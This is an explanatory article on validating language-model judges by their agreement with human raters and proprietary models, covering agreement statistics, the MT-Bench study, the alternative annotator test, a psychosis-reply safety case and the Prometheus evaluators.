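# Validating language-model evaluators by their agreement with humans and with proprietary models

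## What it means to validate an evaluator by agreement

Language models now produce more answers, summaries and computer code than people could read, so other language models do much of the grading. An evaluator model, or judge, receives a request, one or more responses and grading instructions, and returns a verdict. Judges make mistakes, so their users want evidence that the verdicts can be trusted. The usual evidence is agreement with human raters or with a strong proprietary model, one that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic sells access to but does not release. Researchers take close agreement as a sign that the judge grades well.

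### Why models grade models

Older automatic metrics, such as ROUGE and BLEU, score a response by how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) points out that such metrics tend to give low scores to good responses that differ from the reference. People can recognise a good answer that is worded differently, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential study, argued for using a model instead because it can grade far more text and write an explanation of each verdict. The study also documented weaknesses, including position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt.

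*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how judges, first used for scoring, are now also used to label data and provide feedback for training other models. A judge's errors can therefore carry over into the next model.

Judges work in two main formats. In direct assessment, the judge scores a single response, commonly with a whole number from 1 to 5. Suppose the request is to explain to a ten-year-old why the moon changes shape. A judge grading for clarity to a child might give a 3 to an accurate response that uses the phrase "angle of illumination". In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two responses to the same request. If the second response has the child walk around a lamp holding an orange, the judge might return "B". Designers often add a reference answer and a written criterion to the prompt, and ask for comments before the verdict,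 because earlier studies found that these additions bring the verdicts closer to human ones.

The details vary by study. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, allow a tie, show every pair twice with the order swapped, and count a win only when both orders favour the same system. Other studies reduce direct assessment to a yes or no.

### From agreement to trust, step by step

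Indirect validation means judging an evaluator by how closely its verdicts match those of a reference rater, which may be a person, a panel or another model. The procedure has five steps, each of which relies on an assumption. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember what happened during long tasks, is a compact example.

Researchers begin by collecting outputs to grade, and they must assume that this sample resembles what the judge will grade later. AMA-Bench used 300 answers, fifty from each of six task areas. The assumption might not hold here because all 300 answers came from GPT-5.2, while the benchmark also scores smaller models and a range of memory systems, which may make different kinds of mistakes.

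Next they obtain verdicts from the reference rater. At least two people marked each answer correct or incorrect, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers assume that the resulting labels are right. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, reflected this assumption by calling a collection of expert labels a "golden set". They searched for the grading criteria that would maximise the judge's correlation with that set, which favours criteria that reproduce any quirks in the experts' labels.

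Then the judge grades the same outputs. In AMA-Bench the judge was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and it received the same material as the human annotators: the question, a reference answer and the answer under test. This step assumes that the judge and the reference rater have the same task, but often they don't. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers use SummEval, a popular set of human-rated summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. Later studies had judges rate summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales that went up to 3, 10 or 100. One prompt replaced the original definition of fluency with a different one.

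The fourth step is to compute the agreement. Qwen3-32B agreed with the human labels on 278 of 300 answers, or 92.67%. Reporting only this figure assumes that the seven incorrect answers the judge accepted matter as much as the fifteen correct answers it rejected, which may or may not suit the purpose.

The last step is to infer that the judge can evaluate. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that its judges agreed with pooled expert labels about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and concluded that this "supports using the judges to score the benchmark at scale". This inference assumes that the agreement extends beyond the sample and that the judge matched the reference because it detected quality. A judge that responded only to length or a confident tone would also match the reference, as long as those features correlated with quality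 in the sample.

When the reference rater is itself a model, the chain grows longer. The AMA-Bench team also compared Qwen3-32B with four other models and found agreement between 84.7% (DeepSeek-v3.2) and 92.8% (GPT-5.4). For such figures to support the judge's accuracy, somebody must already have shown that the reference models grade well, and the usual way to show that is agreement with people. (One of the four, GPT-5.2, had also written the answers.)

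Prometheus 2 presents a pair of open evaluator models that matched people and proprietary models better than earlier open evaluators did. Of the eight benchmarks behind that result, four used only proprietary models as the reference, three used only people, and one used both. In the paper's discussion of limitations, Kim and colleagues call this comparison an "indirect method" that "may not necessarily be the best approach". They do not withdraw their findings, but they concede that high agreement with GPT-4 or with human raters is a proxy for the quality of an evaluator's judgments. For future work, they suggest pipelines that re-evaluate an evaluator's results and methods that let people review those results efficiently. They also call it crucial to use model-based evaluation together with human evaluation, never alone.

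### What the agreement statistics compute

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to read, but some matches would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts them:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the raters would agree if each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. Suppose a person and a judge each mark eight of ten answers correct and two incorrect. If they agree on seven correct answers and one incorrect answer, observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A judge that marked all ten answers correct without reading them would also reach 80% agreement, but its kappa would be zero.

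Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a common set of chat questions, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The published counts for the AMA-Bench judge give a higher kappa of about 0.83.

Plain kappa penalizes a 4 against a 5 as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so the choice between them matters on graded scales. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, one of the judges matched the pooled expert score exactly on only 66.7% of items on a five-level scale, but it was within one level on 98.5% and had a weighted kappa of 0.84.

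Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson correlation divides the covariance of the two sets by the product of their standard deviations, and it equals 1 when the paired scores lie exactly on an upward-sloping line. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores.

Krippendorff's alpha handles missing ratings, ordered scales and any number of raters. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, such as by the squared distance between scores. By convention, a value above 0.67 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is good.

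These statistics can differ widely on the same data. Suppose a person scores five responses 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores each one point higher, giving 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa (unweighted) | −0.25 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distance) | 0.65 |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1.00 |

If a judge scores every response one point higher than a person does, its scores correlate perfectly with the person's, even though none of them match. This constant error doesn't affect which response ranks best, but it matters if only responses that the judge scores 4 or more are released, because a response the person scored 3 would pass.

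Comparing alpha with Spearman correlation can help show why judges disagree. If judges rank samples similarly but use different parts of the scale, alpha will be low and Spearman correlation high. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, computed both statistics for three judges over 200 samples. The two figures were nearly identical, so where alpha was low (0.42 on one metric), the judges also disagreed about the order of the samples.

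Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, match the statistic to the kind of verdict: accuracy together with kappa for yes-or-no verdicts, weighted kappa or a similar statistic for ratings from 1 to 5, and correlations for continuous scores. They also prove that Pearson and Spearman correlation are equal on yes-or-no verdicts, so reporting both adds no evidence. The 24 papers they surveyed rarely stated the choices behind their reported figures, such as how they treated ties.

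### Reliability and validity

All these numbers describe how two sets of verdicts relate to each other. What we can infer from them about a judge's quality depends on the distinction between reliability and validity, which comes from measurement theory, the branch of social science that deals with turning abstract concepts into scores. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements give the same result, and validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

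A judge that scored essays only by word count would be perfectly reliable but worthless as a measure of accuracy. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) shows formally that a judge's reliability and its validity place no bound on each other. Han and Kim had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judge about 500 pairs of responses three times. Its final verdicts were identical every time, but its kappa with human votes was 0.30. The perfect repeatability gives no reason to think the judge was right, though the low kappa does not prove it was wrong, since each vote came from a single user.

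The same agreement statistic is evidence of reliability when the two raters are interchangeable, but of validity only when one is a reference rater whose own verdicts are valid. Measurement theorists call the latter convergent validity, meaning that a new measure correlates with an established measure of the same thing. Other kinds of validity require that a judge's fluency scores, for example, not track relevance by accident (discriminant validity) and that they predict things that matter outside the test (predictive validity). In *LLJ Cards*, a set of guidelines for using judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) observe that validation typically ends with a correlation against a chosen reference metric and so covers only one aspect of validity.

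AMA-Bench provides one of the other kinds of evidence. It checked whether a memory system's question-answering score predicted how often an agent using that system completed its tasks, and found correlations of 0.96 and 0.98 in two environments. Each correlation was computed from only six systems, but this kind of evidence does not depend on anyone's opinion of the answers.

### Agreement on items and agreement on systems

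Most people who run an evaluation care more about which system is better than about any one answer. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search engines, distinguishes two ways to test a judge. Item-level agreement measures how well the judge's verdicts on individual outputs match the reference verdicts. System-level agreement measures how well the judge's ranking of the systems, based on its combined verdicts for each one, matches the reference ranking.

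A judge that often disagrees with humans on individual items can still rank systems much as humans do. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models grade answers to 400 trivia questions from nine models, some of which also served as judges. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 66 out of 100 on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, while the best judges scored in the high 80s. Yet its ranking of the nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. Thakur and colleagues compare such a judge to a very strict teacher who marks everyone down but still ranks the students correctly. Averaging also helps, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), correlations between human and judge ratings of single responses ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending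 on the trait, and rose substantially when the ratings were averaged for each model.

A judge can also agree with people on almost every item and still rank the systems wrongly. Suppose people find 80 of system A's 100 answers correct and 78 of system B's. A judge agrees with every verdict except that it marks five of B's incorrect answers as correct. Item-level agreement is 97.5%, but the judge gives B 83 correct answers and ranks it above A. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2025) objects to item-level testing in general because it ignores which system produced each response, and so overlooks a judge's bias for or against particular systems.

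Many researchers had found the strict-teacher pattern reassuring, and Han and Kim tested it in a preregistered study. Five judges from three companies re-judged 4,000 pairs of responses on which users of the website Chatbot Arena had voted. Agreement on items was low throughout, with a median kappa of 0.22. Han and Kim compared rankings of the nine systems using Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau ranged from 0.89, which means 2 of the 36 pairs were reversed, down to 0.17, which means 15 were. They had predicted a median above 0.8, but it was 0.67. Nine systems is a small number, but the result shows that low agreement on items does not guarantee sound rankings, so each kind of agreement needs to be checked separately.

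### Five views

Researchers disagree about how to validate a judge. Some think the proper test is agreement with human raters, while others accept agreement with strong proprietary models instead. Some prefer to test the judge on items whose correct verdict is fixed in advance, and others want more models to re-evaluate its verdicts. Still others would combine the judge's many verdicts with a smaller number of human labels, using the labels to correct the verdicts. The choice depends on what an agreement score measures, whether human labels are a sound standard, whether different models make the same mistakes, and what happens once nobody reviews the verdicts.

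## The case for agreement with human raters

Some verdicts can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. No such check exists for whether a reply is helpful or whether its tone suits a grieving customer. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) states that human judgment defines the correct label in such cases. If a judge rates a condolence letter as warm and nearly every reader finds it cold, the judge is wrong, because there is no fact about the letter's warmth beyond how readers perceive it. In these cases, agreement with people is direct evidence that the judge works, since its score should predict their reactions.

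The usual alternative to a language-model judge is another human rater, who will also disagree with colleagues some of the time. The fair standard is therefore the human baseline, meaning how well one human rater agrees with the others on the same items. Suppose a company has three people rate each reply from its support chatbot, and any two of them agree on 80% of replies. If a judge also agrees with each of them on 80%, replacing one rater with the judge changes the ratings about as much as replacing that rater with another person would. The company loses little and can grade every reply instead of a few hundred.

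A sceptic may object that the judge could reach 80% agreement with human raters by rewarding length. Defenders of validation by human agreement can answer that the judge's predictions of human ratings are useful if they stay accurate, whatever cues it uses, and that researchers can repeat the comparison when the outputs change. This answer is good as long as someone keeps collecting human ratings.

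### The MT-Bench result

Much of the view's influence comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Every question has a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Six models answered, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its verdict changed with the order.

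They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters vote the same way on a randomly chosen question. For the first question in each conversation, the results were:

| Raters compared | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| One person and the human majority | 81% | 90% |
| Two random guessers | 33% | 50% |

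The famous figures are in the right-hand column, which leaves out every comparison in which either rater chose a tie or GPT-4 contradicted itself. That removes roughly a third of the comparisons, with the count for GPT-4 and people falling from 1,343 to 859. Many of the missing cases were presumably close calls. Even so, in both columns GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. On the follow-up questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time with ties and 85% without, while people agreed with each other 67% and 82% of the time.

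GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better rater than a person. In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, yet a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that reliably sides with the majority will therefore beat the figure for two people. The highest agreement any judge could reach is that between the majority and individual voters, shown in the third row of the table. GPT-4's 85% without ties is close to the ceiling of 90%, but its 66% with ties is 15 points below the ceiling of 81%.

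The same effect appears when researchers compare a judge with an average of several ratings. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two experts rating one trait agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.40, while two judges agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65. The study warns against concluding that the judges outperformed the experts. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that people did better than judges overall on three benchmarks once both were compared in the same way.

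When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's in the MT-Bench study, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This is some evidence that GPT-4 noticed things people had missed, although a fluent explanation can also persuade people who were right the first time. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. The study included both GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, so many of its pairs were unequal. Someone choosing between two versions of the same product should expect agreement closer to 70%.

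Researchers still validate judges by comparing judge-human agreement with agreement among the humans. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators labelled whether model responses contained particular violations. The judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.71, compared with 0.76 among the annotators themselves.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

The figures 0.71 and 0.76 alone don't show whether the gap between them is small enough to ignore, or whether it would persist in a second sample. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. The test needs at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

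Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have each labelled the same 100 replies as good, fair or poor. The researcher first leaves Ana out. For each reply, the researcher finds the share of the remaining raters, Ben and Chloe, whose label matches the judge's, and the share whose label matches Ana's. (With numerical ratings, the researcher instead measures the distance from the other raters' scores.) Whichever of the judge and Ana has the higher share earns a point, and both earn one if they tie. Each one's average points over all the replies is their advantage probability.

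Say the judge matches Ben and Chloe better than Ana does on 15 replies, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The judge's advantage probability is then 0.80 and Ana's is 0.85. She is the slightly better rater, but she also costs much more. The test therefore subtracts a cost margin, written ε, from her figure. The null hypothesis, which the data must overturn, is that the judge is still no better than Ana after this subtraction:

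judge's probability ≤ Ana's probability − ε

A paired t-test on the 100 replies then determines whether the data reject this hypothesis. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. In the example, the observed gap of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.059. With a margin of 0.2, the test statistic is (0.05 − 0.20) / 0.059, or about −2.5, so the test rejects the hypothesis and the judge wins against Ana. With a margin of 0.1, the statistic is only about −0.8, which is not enough to reject the hypothesis, so the judge does not win.

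The researcher repeats the procedure with Ben left out and then with Chloe left out. Running several tests raises the chance of a lucky win, so the researcher applies a correction that limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

This procedure defines exactly what it means to say that replacing a rater "loses little", but the definition depends on the margin. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, almost every model passed on almost every dataset at margins above 0.3, and almost every one failed below 0.05. Their rule of thumb is most lenient when the raters are experts, because replacing experts saves the most money and because experts are more reliable. A hospital might prefer to be strictest when replacing experts. Calderon and colleagues allow this, since they accept any margin that a researcher can justify,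 and the consequences of mistakes can be part of the justification.

The test covered ten datasets and six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. Whether a model passed often depended on the feature it was judging. In photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

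MT-Bench was the only dataset on which no model passed. GPT-4o matched the majority of the experts on 68% of items but won against none of the three experts in the main experiment. The sample had only 120 comparisons with about two labels each, so leaving out one rater usually left a single person to compare with. The failure doesn't overturn the 2023 result, but it shows that two similar agreement rates are weaker evidence than a passed test.

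The alternative annotator test also requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourced work. Omar and colleagues, whose team includes all three designers of the original test, removed that requirement. Their version repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. The judge passes if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that the swap increases disagreement (one minus alpha) by less than 10%. On the summaries in SummEval, for example, human raters had an alpha of 0.60, so disagreement was 0.40 and alpha had to stay above 0.56. Replacing one of the three human labels with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.65.

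One of their datasets allowed a check on the whole approach because it consists of small photographs with known correct labels. The average person labels 94% of them correctly. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the agreement test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that a test based only on agreement can pick out accurate raters, but it is less informative about tone or helpfulness because people rarely disagree when naming objects in pictures.

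Other researchers use looser tests for replacing human raters. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which covers grading students' answers, reports that a model could replace one human rater on 91 of 103 criteria. That figure counts every criterion for which at least one combination of model and prompt worked, so it doesn't show that any single combination worked for all 91.

### From correlation to kappa

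How well a judge appears to perform also depends on the statistic used to measure agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers from question-answering systems. Three trained annotators scored every answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer, and each judge did the same.

Han and colleagues first required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 judges met that threshold. Because correlation doesn't detect whether a judge is consistently harsh or lenient, they also computed each judge's kappa with each annotator separately and averaged the three values. This average is directly comparable to the annotators' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. GPT-4o met the correlation threshold with 0.818, but its kappa of 0.728 kept it out of the top tier.

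Twenty-seven judges reached that tier. Han and colleagues classed 23 as "human-like", within one standard deviation of the human average, and four as "super-consistent", above that range. The tier was easier to reach than it sounds because the human average in this step varied with the judge under test. One judge qualified with a kappa of 0.753, and only five of the 54 judges reached 0.801. The super-consistent judges may be more reliable than any one person, or they may ignore subtleties over which people reasonably differ. Han and colleagues say that their benchmark cannot determine which is true.

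The results also support human validation, because a model's general ability was a poor guide to its quality as a judge. GPT-5-chat had a kappa of 0.720, while Mixtral 8x22B, an older open model, had the highest at 0.813. Few people would have guessed that order without the human labels. However, the task was to check answers against a reference, and a judge that does this well may still be poor at predicting which of two replies people prefer.

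### How far results vary by task

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest evidence on this point in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* They tested 11 models on more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets that people had already rated, prompting the models with the human raters' original instructions where available. They measured agreement with kappa for categories and Spearman correlation for graded ratings. Where several people had rated each item, they also estimated an upper bound from how well one person's ratings agreed with the pooled ratings. GPT-4o was the strongest judge overall, but its results ranged from better than the human bound to worse than chance.

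| What the raters judged | Statistic | GPT-4o | Human bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Plausibility of replies in phone calls (Switchboard) | Spearman | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Chat replies (Topical Chat) | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

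Agreement on safety was low partly because models often refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and the researchers replaced such responses with random labels. But random labels alone would push kappa towards zero, not below it. Agreement also varied within a single task. On a test of whether responses follow instructions, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on ordinary examples and 0.58 on examples written to mislead the judge.

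Bavaresco and colleagues found two patterns that suggest a result from one setting may not hold in another. On graded ratings, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Every model also agreed with people more closely about text written by people than about text from models, which is what judges usually grade. They advise validating a judge against human labels for the particular task before using it. This advice fits the replacement argument, which is about a particular group of raters doing a particular job.

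Those models are now old, but results still vary with newer ones. Omar and colleagues tested 18 recent models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Every judge passed when rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human raters agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.90. Replacing one of the three human raters with the best judge for that dataset lowered alpha to 0.61.

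Omar and colleagues also found very low human agreement, with alpha below 0.2, in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs. They advise against running the test at that level. If people barely agree with one another, a judge can pass without having learned anything, because there is little agreement for it to reduce. The claim that human judgment defines the right answer is most natural for preferences, but a single human answer is also hardest to find there. Why raters disagree and how often they are mistaken are questions about the labels themselves.

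### A worked case: replies to users showing psychosis

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, validated judges for one narrow task, as recommended. They wanted to know whether a model could check how chatbots respond to people with delusions or hallucinations. They took 16 descriptions of patients from the clinical literature, had a model rewrite them as first-person messages, and collected a reply to each message from four chatbots, for a total of 64. In one message, the speaker claimed to have great powers and to see green shadows plotting against them. Llama 3.1 suggested creating a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical".

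The researchers wrote seven yes-or-no criteria with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, including whether the reply validates the delusion, whether it embellishes it, and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two people applied all seven to every reply, making 448 judgments each, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80. They discussed the disagreements and settled on a consensus label for each case. Three judges that had written none of the replies answered the same questions.

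Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 against the consensus, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. Agreement varied widely by criterion. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, and the majority vote had a kappa of 0.97. The majority vote's kappa was only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the delusion. Reese and colleagues attribute the gap to how concrete the criteria are, since a suggestion to see a doctor is easy to spot but judging embellishment takes interpretation.

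These results support some uses of the judges. A developer could reasonably use Gemini to search thousands of replies for missing referrals, or to compare how often two versions of a chatbot omit them. The developer would first need to run a short check on new messages, because 16 is a small number. People would still need to rate embellishment. An average over all seven criteria would be a poor basis for either decision.

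The developer also could not use the judges to certify that a chatbot is safe for people with psychosis. Neither rater had clinical training, so the agreement shows that a judge applies the criteria much as two carefully briefed non-clinicians would. The study also had no control messages from people without psychosis, so it did not test how a judge would treat a reply to, for example, a novelist inventing a character with magical powers. Most importantly, the claim that human judgment defines the correct label is much weaker here than for tone or preference, because whether a reply makes a delusion worse depends on what happens to the patient, and raters who agree about that can still be wrong.

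## The case for agreement with proprietary models

Few teams can afford to collect human labels, as Reese and colleagues did, for every criterion they care about. A publisher might want to know which model explains science most clearly to a seven-year-old, and a game studio might want to know which one writes the funniest dialogue. Nobody has collected human ratings for either. A strong proprietary model can score thousands of responses on such a criterion overnight, so many researchers use its scores as the reference and check whether a cheaper evaluator reproduces them.

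If GPT-4's scores track human scores, and an open evaluator's scores track GPT-4's, then the open evaluator's scores should track human scores too. Factories use the same reasoning when they compare their thermometers with one that a laboratory has already checked, instead of sending every thermometer to the laboratory. A single model also applies the same instructions to every response, while a panel of people may change their standards over time or disagree with one another.

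There are good reasons to grade with an open evaluator instead of the proprietary model itself. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) object in *Prometheus* that outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4 and that its owner can change it at any time, so a later team may be unable to repeat an evaluation. Using it to grade a set of models on 1,000 test items could also cost more than $2,000. They propose using the proprietary model to train and test an open evaluator, which researchers then run on their own computers. Anyone can inspect the open evaluator, and it stays the same unless somebody changes it.

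### An evaluator trained on GPT-4's output

Kim and colleagues began by writing 50 rubrics. A rubric names a criterion, such as whether a message is formal enough to send to one's boss, and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 expanded the 50 rubrics into 1,000, wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, and wrote five responses to each instruction, with feedback on each response. The researchers gave GPT-4 the score first and asked for a response and feedback to match. They used the resulting 100,000 scored responses to fine-tune (train further) Llama-2-Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to write feedback followed by a score. They called the fine-tuned model Prometheus.

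Evaluation ability is hard to measure directly, so Kim and colleagues judged their evaluator, Prometheus, by how closely its scores matched those of humans and GPT-4. People scored responses under 45 rubrics, and Prometheus's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with theirs. The correlation with the human scores was 0.882 for GPT-4 and only 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a cheaper proprietary model. When people compared feedback written by Prometheus and by GPT-4, they preferred Prometheus's 58.67% of the time.

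This is good evidence for the thermometer argument, since a model that learned to grade from GPT-4's output agreed with people about as closely as GPT-4 did. The correlations are probably higher than a user should expect, though. Some of the responses came from Feedback Bench, a test set that the researchers built the same way as the training data, with one response written to merit each score. Responses that range evenly from very bad to excellent are easy to rank. On FLASK, a benchmark of responses from four ordinary chatbots, the same evaluator's correlation with people was 0.449.

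### Eight benchmarks for Prometheus 2

That figure comes from the Prometheus 2 paper, in which Kim and colleagues wanted to build an evaluator that could also compare pairs of responses. They made the pairwise training data from the old dataset. Each of its 20,000 instructions had five responses, which form ten possible pairs, so the dataset gave 200,000 pairs in total. They treated the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one, and GPT-4-1106, a later version of GPT-4, wrote a comparison of the two.

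The researchers trained one copy of an open model to score and another to compare, then blended the two copies' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. In the simplest version, θd stands for the weights of the scoring copy, θp for those of the comparing copy, and α for the share given to the first:

θ = α·θd + (1 − α)·θp

Prometheus 2 presents two evaluators, the smaller Prometheus-2-7B and the larger Prometheus-2-8x7B, and tests both on eight benchmarks, four of which use direct assessment. The first table shows the Pearson correlation between each evaluator's scores and the reference rater's.

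| Benchmark | Reference rater | Prometheus-2-8x7B | GPT-4-1106 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Bench | GPT-4-1106 | 0.685 | – | 0.694 |
| Vicuna Bench | Claude 3 Opus | 0.635 | 0.694 | – |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4-1106 | 0.665 | – | 0.717 |
| MT-Bench | Claude 3 Opus | 0.614 | 0.717 | – |
| FLASK | GPT-4-1106 | 0.659 | – | 0.736 |
| FLASK | Claude 3 Opus | 0.626 | 0.736 | – |
| FLASK | People | 0.555 | 0.679 | 0.573 |
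| Feedback Bench | GPT-4-0613 | 0.898 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

The other four benchmarks use pairwise comparison. The second table shows how often each evaluator chose the response labeled as better, excluding ties.

| Benchmark | Source of labels | Prometheus-2-7B | Prometheus-2-8x7B | GPT-4-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH Alignment | People | 74.66% | 85.52% | 90.95% |
| MT-Bench Human Judgment | People | 70.78% | 71.96% | 79.90% |
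| Auto-J Eval | People | 75.07% | 79.98% | 83.12% |
| Preference Bench | GPT-4 | 93.25% | 90.65% | 85.50% |

FLASK is the most informative of the eight because it has scores from both people and models for the same responses. On FLASK, Prometheus-2-8x7B had a correlation of 0.555 with people, a clear improvement over two earlier open evaluators, Auto-J (0.473) and the first Prometheus (0.449).

FLASK also provides the best support for using a proprietary reference. The paper reports results for twelve evaluators besides GPT-4-1106. Ranking them by their correlation with GPT-4-1106 gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their correlation with people (Spearman correlation 0.87). The top three are the same in both rankings, so a team with no human scores would have picked the evaluator that agrees best with people. The middle of the order is less dependable. Auto-J ranks eighth by agreement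 with GPT-4-1106 but fourth by agreement with people.

Both kinds of reference also led to the same conclusion about how to train an evaluator. Training one large model on both formats at once gave an average correlation of 0.595 with GPT-4-1106 and an average accuracy of 75.29% on the human-labelled pairs. Blending raised these to 0.670 and 79.15%.

A researcher who used Claude 3 Opus's scores in place of human ones would still have overestimated how closely GPT-4 and Prometheus 2 agree with people. GPT-4-1106 and Claude 3 Opus correlated with each other at 0.736, but with people at 0.679 and 0.573, respectively. Prometheus-2-8x7B also agreed more with both models than with people. The models may share errors, or the human scores may contain more random noise, which lowers every correlation with them.

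### Training and testing on the same model's labels

The correlation of 0.898 on Feedback Bench is by far the highest in the first table, but it is the least informative about quality. GPT-4 wrote the responses, feedback and scores that Prometheus 2 learned from. The test responses are new, but GPT-4 wrote and scored them using the same procedure. An evaluator can therefore do well by learning how GPT-4 writes when asked for a response that deserves a score of 2.

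Suppose that GPT-4 usually ends a response written to deserve a 2 with a vague sentence. An evaluator that learned to give a 2 to anything with a vague ending would do well on the test, but it would also mark down an excellent answer that ended vaguely. The researchers knew about this danger and removed one such cue by keeping response length uniform across scores, but they could not remove cues that nobody had noticed.

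Preference Bench pairs up the responses from Feedback Bench, so its labels also derive from GPT-4. On the three benchmarks with human labels, Prometheus-2-7B trailed GPT-4-1106 by between 8 and 16 percentage points. On Preference Bench it led by almost 8, and it also beat its larger sibling, which did better on the other three. It seems more plausible that Preference Bench measures fit to the source of its labels than that the smallest model in the table is the best evaluator. GPT-4-1106 would then have lost points for departing from scores that an older version of GPT-4 had written responses to match.

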